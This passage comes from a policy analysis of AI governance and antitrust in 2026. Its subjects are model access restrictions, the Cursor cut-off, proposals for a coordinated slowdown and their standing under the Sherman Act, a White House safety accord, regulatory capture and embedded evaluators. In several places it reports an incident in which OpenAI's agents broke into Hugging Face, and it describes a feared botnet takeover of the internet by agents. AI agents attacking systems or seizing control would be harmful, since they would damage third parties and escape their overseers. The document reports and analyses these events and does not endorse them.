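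The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company that owned three of the four mountains at Aspen ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth and wouldn't sell its rival tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because it had given up sales that customers wanted without a good business reason. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court declined to extend that reasoning to Verizon, which was accused of giving rivals poor access to its telephone network. Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, points out in the slides *Antitrust for the AI Era* (2026) that the exception survives. In *Viamedia* (2020), an appeals court rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended such claims altogether.

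A security firm that sued Anthropic over Mythos Preview would probably lose. It would have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, which is difficult when OpenAI sells strong models for the same work. Mythos Preview was new, so Anthropic had not ended an established arrangement, as the ski company had in Aspen Skiing. The danger of misuse is also a plausible business reason for refusing to sell, even if Anthropic benefits from the refusal.

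### The Cursor cut-off

Cursor, a tool in which programmers work with AI agents, fits the exception slightly better because OpenAI had supplied it for nearly four years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and provide no new ones in the meantime.

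OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gave distrust as the reason. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership. Safety was a minor part of the explanation. OpenAI mentioned that custom contracts help large partners use its models safely, and that Astra brought more responsibility for how customers used it, but didn't claim that Cursor or its users were dangerous.

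OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the decision, because its coding agent, Codex, competes with Cursor. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit had launched Grok 4.5 together in July. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) judged that the decision would strengthen Codex, although programmers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor by paying through their own accounts.

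The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended access beyond 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that gives the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal has stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their output. If those protections address OpenAI's concern, a stricter contract was a workable alternative to a cut-off, though the threat of a cut-off may have helped OpenAI get that contract. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained the reversal, and repeats TechCrunch's guess that the company did not want to lose a popular sales channel before going public.

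Anthropic had been more direct in June 2025, when it cut most of the Claude access it sold to Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Both laboratories have therefore been willing to cut off a competitor's tool without citing safety, which makes it less likely that a laboratory would invent a danger just to drop one rival. A safety reason is more useful to a company that wants to turn away thousands of customers at once without annoying them or attracting regulators.

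### Separating caution from advantage

Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview. Maintainers confirmed and patched several of the flaws it found, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For unpatched flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the details of the flaws that don't reveal anything useful to attackers. Once the company releases those details, anyone can recompute the hashes, and a match proves that Anthropic already had the details in April.

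The hashes can't show whether public models would have found the same flaws. An independent laboratory could test this by giving Mythos and the best public models the same code and budget. If the public models found nearly everything, withholding Mythos would protect very little. Anthropic reported in November that an unnamed security firm had tried something like this with Mythos 5.2, and that one in six of the confirmed bugs had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested. At least one other model had therefore found each of the rest. This only hints that the gap between Mythos and public models had become modest by then, because the result came through Anthropic and some of the other models may also have been restricted.

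UK AISI and METR were among the outsiders who tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. The published evidence for Astra's Critical rating comes mainly from OpenAI's own assessment, although OpenAI was reporting two newly found flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who can confirm them.

The second kind of evidence is published admission rules, and Anthropic's have improved. Singh's complaint about unclear criteria was fair in April, but a small testing firm can now read what it needs to prove. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer, and it kept the names of Astra's first corporate testers secret. Both companies could also publish how many applicants they reject and how long approval takes, with separate figures for small firms and for their own competitors.

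How long a developer restricts access is informative only when compared with how long the danger lasts. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. It opened applications after about six months. By early November, anyone could download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by the company's own figures nearly matched July's leading American models on one test of exploiting software flaws. That timing is consistent with a restriction that gave defenders a head start and was loosened roughly when it stopped serving that purpose. The safety reason would have been much harder to believe if Anthropic had still been limiting Mythos Preview to its original partners after comparable models were free to download.

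OpenAI has restricted GPT-6 Astra's advanced abilities for only three months, which is too short a time to draw the same conclusion. A better sign will be whether it loosens the limits for small security teams once other companies offer models that are just as good at hacking.

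## Agreements among leading developers to slow down or share safety work

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided alone to limit who could use their strongest models. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the leading companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he did not want them to stop training. This proposal would need his competitors' help.

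Amodei gave two reasons. The first is that AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, which he believes has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a delay would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or mount a coherent attack. Researchers can now study these behaviours directly, and he believes an extra year or two of such work would greatly reduce the danger.

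### Why a company won't slow down alone

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, are each deciding whether to delay a new model by six months. The delay costs each of them $1 billion if both delay. A laboratory that delays alone loses $4 billion, and its rival gains $3 billion. Each delay also makes an accident less likely, which is worth $2 billion to both laboratories, because an accident at either one would hurt the whole industry. The net results, in billions of dollars, are:

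| | B delays | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A +3, B +3 | A −2, B +5 |
| A carries on | A +5, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

A earns more by carrying on whether or not B delays, and the same is true of B. So neither delays, and both miss the $3 billion they could have earned by delaying together.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) uses this logic to explain why a 2023 open letter failed. The letter, from a think tank called the Future of Life Institute, asked every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

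Companies sometimes slow down on their own. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that OpenAI paused some training and slowed other development after the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and a laboratory that hasn't had such an embarrassment has less reason to stop.

A price-fixing cartel would produce much the same table, since every member profits if all of them hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. In the example the gain comes from fewer accidents, but companies could also gain from an agreed delay by spending less on training and selling their old models for longer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests this motive, and points out that OpenAI's losses kept growing in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue. The explanation fits Anthropic less well, because it has had two profitable quarters in a row, according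 to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the company that is winning the race should set its speed.

### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Singh invoked against Project Glasswing, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and they use two methods to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

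Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or limit output. Companies cannot defend such an agreement by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release no new models for six months, that would look like a limit on output. Holland & Knight contrasts this with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would probably weigh the benefits and harms of the second agreement.

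Even under the rule of reason, a judge might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that such competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more generous to AI laboratories because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. This is a fair argument, although bad engineering can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

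Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive because private plaintiffs can collect three times their loss. If ten million subscribers proved that an agreed delay had made their subscriptions worth $2 a month less for six months, their loss would be $120 million and the companies would owe them $360 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government has decided not to.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lowers this risk for joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and the Act can limit damages to the actual loss, which is $120 million in the example. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that well-drafted safety projects could qualify, since the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output,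 so it could protect two laboratories that test each other's models but not two that agree to delay them. It also suits formal projects better than urgent ones, because companies must notify the government to get its full protection.

### From shared warnings to a joint pause

Felstead discusses a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would stop work on it and tell the other developers, who would pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

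| Arrangement | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories warn one another about flaws and attacks | Low | They share technical facts and promise nothing about products |
| Each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each laboratory has a contract with the same auditor, which can order pauses | Medium | One laboratory's failure can hold up another's product |
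| Laboratories promise one another to pause | High | A court may see a limit on output |
| A law requires the pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The legal risk of a shared auditor may depend on where someone sues. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casinos that fed private booking data into the same pricing software. A year earlier, the appeals court that covers California had upheld the dismissal of a similar Las Vegas case. AI developers would face less legal risk if their auditor never passed one company's confidential plans to another.

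Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also give a plaintiff proof that an agreement existed. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan to open the companies to evaluators with the old railway cartels, which lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others. The comparison is weak if the evaluators check only safety practices and report only to the public or the government, but much stronger if they tell each laboratory when its rivals plan to release their next models.

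### The request for a waiver

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

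The second step is the one that conflicts with competition law. Holland & Knight says this step could limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. For example, a developer whose model could break into software at a certain success rate might have to pass specified safety checks before developing it further.

Amodei acknowledged the legal problem. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him as writing that the government would not have to join the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He preferred regulation, which would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to cooperate voluntarily in the meantime because laws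 take time to pass.

A waiver for conversations would not cover an agreement about speed, though people often confused the two in the public debate. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support on the day the essay appeared. But Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that the three needed no waiver to talk about it. OpenAI would benefit from a waiver as much as Anthropic would, so Lehane's statement is fairly good evidence that company lawyers will approve some of these talks.

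On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to the Indian Express. He called this his personal opinion. David Sacks had made a similar accusation against Anthropic in July, during a dispute over open-weight models. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" could not be allowed to write the rules behind a waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest too.

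Ferguson was right to worry about combining a law that raises the cost of entry with an exemption, because the incumbents could then slow down together without much fear of a challenger. The law alone would leave the incumbents competing with one another, and the exemption alone would leave newcomers free to overtake them.

The request also seems to have grown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. On the same day, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

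### Does existing law already allow safety cooperation?

Several present and former officials think existing law is sufficient, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products, and that AI had no exemption from them. Stanley Woodward, the senior Justice Department official overseeing antitrust, also thought the existing framework was sufficient, and said that any leading laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting".

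These are good answers for laboratories that want to compare tests or warn one another about attacks, but they don't establish that the laboratories could agree to delay their models. The analysis on Mondaq makes the same distinction, noting that discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation come closer to what the law forbids.

Legal uncertainty seems to discourage some cooperation that might be lawful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helps Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. People who report this fear often want legal protection, so they have a reason to stress it. But the caution is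 plausible here, because companies that share lists of suspicious customers could easily end up jointly refusing to serve the same ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on sale. Felstead (2025) thinks this limit may reflect the same legal caution. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists other ways laboratories could work together, including pooling computing power for safety tests. That would help smaller laboratories most, as long as the large ones let them in.

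### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but say that an agreement to do so would make their subscriptions less valuable. They argue that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

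Their evidence is mostly public statements, including the July statement and the executives' replies to Amodei. Praising an essay does not commit a company to delaying a model, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since then.

The subscribers must also show that they were harmed. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they offered no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers may also struggle to prove that a better model would have arrived sooner.

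Even a weak lawsuit costs money to defend, and this one was filed before any of the companies had announced a joint slowdown. It gives their lawyers a concrete reason for caution, whatever federal officials say they intend.

### The tools available in December 2026

A laboratory could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, the procedure Singh recommended for Glasswing. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Answers often take months, according to Just Security. That delay is acceptable for a plan to test next year's models together, but too long for a warning about an attack in progress.

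The Justice Department and the FTC could also issue guidance like their 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which said that competitors could generally share technical information about threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. The statement distinguished this from information about prices, output, customers or business plans. Congress put similar protection into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later. This approach suits warnings about flaws in AI models, but not an agreement on how fast to develop them.

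The two agencies currently have no general guidance on cooperation between competitors. Their 2000 guidelines explained how they judged such projects and described some they were unlikely to challenge. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the dissent of Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into a replacement, and DOJ (2026) extended the comment deadline to 21 May. In September Woodward said that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety.

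The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, surveyed antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another objected to letting the agencies balance safety against competition, arguing that this would invite them to weigh other social goals in later cases. The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) explains that it tells prosecutors how to judge a single company's controls over its AI systems.

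New guidance would say only when the federal agencies intend to sue. A judge might find it persuasive, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still bring their own cases. For this reason, the Just Security article supports a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced in July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. (Its authors had developed an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors.)

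The bill would protect information sharing about listed dangers, including biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. It would also protect companies that coordinate a delay in developing or releasing a model. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce one of the listed dangers. The department could ask a court to stop the arrangement if it seemed likely to make the danger worse.

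These are serious safeguards, but the word "only" would be hard to apply. Almost any joint delay saves the participating companies money and may protect their position, even if they agreed to it out of fear. A judge would need to decide whether those benefits were a purpose of the agreement or a side effect, and the details of the delay would be some of the best evidence.

### Who keeps the lead after a slowdown

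The effect of a slowdown on competition depends on who has to slow down. If the leaders are L months ahead, the slowdown costs them d months of progress and it costs their rivals r months, then

new lead = L − d + r

Meserole estimated that American models lead foreign ones by four to six months, down from 12 to 18 months. If the lead is four months and the leaders lose six, they would fall two months behind.

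| Design | Leaders lose | Rivals lose | Leaders' lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leaders slow down | 6 months | 0 | −2 months |
| Everyone stops for six months | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Nobody may pass the leaders' present level for six months | 6 months | 2 months | 0 |

In the first case, the rivals catch up after four months and end up two months ahead. If everyone stops, the leaders keep their whole lead. Under a ceiling, the rivals can keep working until they reach the leaders' level after four months, but must then wait for the remaining two, so all the companies start again from the same place.

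The arithmetic assumes that rivals can progress without help from the leaders. If rivals rely heavily on distillation, they will slow down when the leaders do, and the leaders would lose less by slowing alone than it seems. The argument over distillation therefore affects the case for a waiver, because the less rivals depend on copying, the more the leaders need everyone else to be bound.

A leading company that cared only about its position would want all developers to stop completely. This would halt small developers whose models are nowhere near dangerous, which protects the leaders without making anyone much safer. A ceiling on capability applies only near the level where the danger is supposed to begin. A leading company that accepted a ceiling would be giving up its advantage, which would be better evidence of sincerity than signing a plan that preserved it.

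Amodei says coordination would let the companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". He argues that a lead makes AI safer by giving companies room to be careful. That argument depends on the leaders being more careful than their rivals, which is harder to assume after the Hugging Face incident. Customers would also lose the cheaper alternatives that close competition brings.

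The second step of Amodei's plan would cover only companies in democratic countries. For a Chinese laboratory such as Moonshot, this would be the case in the first row of the table, with every American company among the leaders. The American lead would survive only if China agreed to the same limits or if chip controls slowed its laboratories by a similar amount. With a six-month slowdown, the controls would have to delay Chinese laboratories by at least two months just to keep the Americans level. Amodei wants both an agreement and chip controls, but the controls make an agreement harder to get. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware.

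If the companies published the safety methods they developed during the delay, small and open-weight developers could use them too; otherwise, outsiders would have to repeat the work before they could pass the same checks. An agreement with a fixed end date would be easier to trust than one that its members could keep renewing. The members could also promise to move the computing power they saved into safety research, which would answer the suspicion that they only wanted to save money.

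### The White House accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown and called the claim that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

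The one-page document contains four commitments:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and tries to prevent them from hacking other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives both sets of reports.

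None of this is legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories chose no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could keep the same promise while running very different checks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

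The accord doesn't ask anyone to slow down, so it avoids the greatest risk under Section 1. A company that hires an auditor and sets up a board committee still competes as hard as before. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards, which needs more care. Trump's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law, and only Congress could do so. If they used a meeting to agree on release dates, a court could treat that like any other agreement between competitors.

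The meetings also give six large firms early influence over future law, since the accord leaves open the possibility that governments will adopt the firms' standards. Gomez's objection to a waiver applies here too. The firms could choose tests they already pass, or an audit that costs a small developer as much as it costs Google. No start-up signed the accord. Meta and Nvidia have published open-weight models, but neither depends on selling them, so neither represents small open-weight developers well.

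One respondent to the Chamber's survey suggested that a standards organisation could do this work under present antitrust law. It could publish drafts, admit small developers and record who voted for what. The companies have a reason to accept this, because open meetings would also help them if subscribers sued again.

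## How companies influence the rules and the evaluators

The White House accord gives six large firms an early say in the standards that may later bind the whole industry. Economists use the term regulatory capture when a rule or regulator ends up serving the firms it governs at the public's expense.

In his classic 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because governments can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping newcomers out. They tend to get their way because each firm stands to gain a lot while each customer loses little. Suppose a licensing rule costs 100 million customers $1 a year each and gives five established firms $20 million each. A customer has little reason to fight a $1 charge, but each firm could spend millions on lobbying and still come out ahead.

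AI fits this account only partly, because the companies and investors that would lose from strict rules are also well organised and rich enough to hire lobbyists. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models, and investors such as a16z own shares in the large firms' challengers.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why such rules often have sincere supporters too. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they faced no legal competition that day. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons in public while quietly accepting the bootleggers' help.

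The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported Sunday bans on alcohol sales. The comparison is more useful as a reason to look at how a rule works than as evidence that the advocates are wrong, since alcohol harms people whoever profits from a ban. The Sunday laws closed the legal shops and left the bootleggers alone, so an AI rule deserves suspicion if it spares the firm that promotes it. The other side of the argument also has its bootleggers, since companies that profit from selling chips and renting out computers oppose limits on open-weight models alongside programmers who believe in open software.

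### Strict rules for rivals, weak rules for everyone

Stigler's theory is about rules that help incumbents and harm their rivals by being too strict for newcomers. Later researchers added the opposite case, in which an industry persuades the government to adopt weak rules or none. This helps most of the industry and harms everyone else.

A company can seek both restrictions on its competitors and lighter rules for itself. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. It also asked the federal government to shield developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily. The ban would have removed some of OpenAI's cheapest competitors, and the shield would have reduced the legal duties of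 American developers generally. OpenAI had a security argument for the ban, but Chinese models that customers run on their own computers do not need to send data to China.

### What people close to the process say

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes bad laws that no company asked for and good laws that companies lobbied for.

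The study used 17 interviews from January and February 2024, mostly with people in the United States, including a congressional staffer, academics and think tank employees. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which ones mattered in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
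|---|---|
| Steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Meetings, dinners and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Funding or hiring academics | 10 |
| Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Officials' respect for experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees worried about weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. A think-tank executive said that AI developers had not yet made enough money to need protection. That was reasonable in early 2024, but Anthropic has since turned a profit. An economist said that the concern about regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". That is still a good point about training, but start-ups that build agents on rented models are more exposed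 to such barriers.

A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company asks lawmakers to make its existing practices compulsory. This costs the company nothing extra and forces its competitors to catch up.

Small companies lobby for favourable rules too. Two interviewees separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who joined the start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. If he had succeeded, a smaller competitor would have weakened a rule that also covered the largest firms.

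Public records collected by Wei and colleagues show that access to policymakers was unequal. In 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States more than doubled, and industry hired 85% of them. Industry also accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission. Even so, most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

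Interviews can reveal things that lobbying registers don't record, such as what lobbyists say over dinner. But the researchers did not choose the interviewees at random, and some interviewees worked for groups that compete with companies for officials' attention. The interviews also took place before any of the American frontier AI laws existed.

### What 100 news stories can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to sponsoring conferences, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They took 25 of the articles from a collection they had already made on the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

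The result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. Neither figure shows how common lobbying is. Companies do most of it in private, where reporters seldom see it, and the researchers built their own collection from articles about influence.

The results also depended heavily on judgement. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion and dropped the cases they couldn't resolve. Their list also includes companies disregarding existing laws, which is serious but isn't an attempt to influence new ones.

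Birhane and colleagues identified 11 arguments that companies and officials repeatedly used, all of them for fewer, later or voluntary rules. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. None supports strict safety rules that would burden competitors. The articles they studied end in March 2025, well before Amodei asked for a slower pace, so a newer sample might look different. For that period, though, the evidence fits the fear that companies will weaken the rules much better than the fear that they will use strict rules against competitors.

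Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how companies can use safety work to weaken the law. Companies develop technical measures, such as encryption or synthetic data that imitates real people's records, and present them as answers to public concerns. They can then argue that, because of these measures, the law doesn't apply to them or needn't be so strict. For example, a company might claim that a privacy law doesn't cover its training data because the data is synthetic, even if some real people are still recognisable in it.

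None of these studies traces a particular clause to a particular company. Researchers could do that by comparing companies' requests and meeting dates with successive drafts of a bill. The audit requirement that California dropped from SB 53 would be a good place to start.

### Which companies backed the state laws

If the largest firms used safety rules to keep out competitors, they should have welcomed the state bills. Most of them didn't.

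| Bill | Support among AI firms and their owners | Opposition or requests for changes |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI asked for other ways to comply; industry trade groups opposed it |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI, once the governor had agreed to sign | A super PAC backed by a16z |

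Anthropic fits the critics' account best. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic had published one in 2023, so the law put little burden on it. This is what the former congressional staffer described. But a company that believed in safety frameworks would also have written one early and then supported a law requiring them. The evidence from SB 1047 is also mixed. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, even though the bill would have exposed the company to lawsuits. But it said this only after asking lawmakers to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

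OpenAI changed its position on safety regulation. In August 2024, OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to Senator Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and that regulation should be left to the federal government. In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. The break-in may explain the change. OpenAI may also want a national law to free it from stricter state laws, an exemption it had already asked for in 2025. Supporting a federal bill that left stricter state laws in place would be better evidence that it had changed its mind.

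Disclosure records show how much companies spend on lobbying but not what outcomes they want. In 2024 Meta spent more than $24 million on lobbying the federal government, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta's total covers issues from privacy to taxes, so it can't be compared directly with the others. The records also leave out election spending.

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed one called Leading the Future with over $100 million. It supports candidates who prefer light national rules to separate state ones, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York politician who sponsored the RAISE Act. Birhane and colleagues list Mark Zuckerberg as a founder of Leading the Future, but Meta set up its own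 committees.

Brockman gave his own money, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI later spoke in favour of the law Bores sponsored. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards, which means incumbents have funded both sides of the argument.

For most of 2024 and 2025, the large firms shared the goal of weaker rules, so on this record the critics are wrong to describe them as a bloc that wants regulation. The critics' suspicion is more reasonable about one or two companies and about particular details, such as where a threshold falls or who may carry out an audit.

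### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Laws and accords that rely on outside checks need evaluators to carry them out. One evaluator, METR, began by testing models shortly before release, when companies chose to allow it. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "informal" and calls for formal arrangements in which companies commit to giving access.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see models the company never plans to release, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face incident. In October 2026, Anthropic became the first company to give METR this kind of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff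 to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see the unpublished material and tell the public what they conclude.

This only works if the evaluators can publish bad news. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports and may ask it to remove only specific material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may describe what it removed and say whether it thought the removal was justified.

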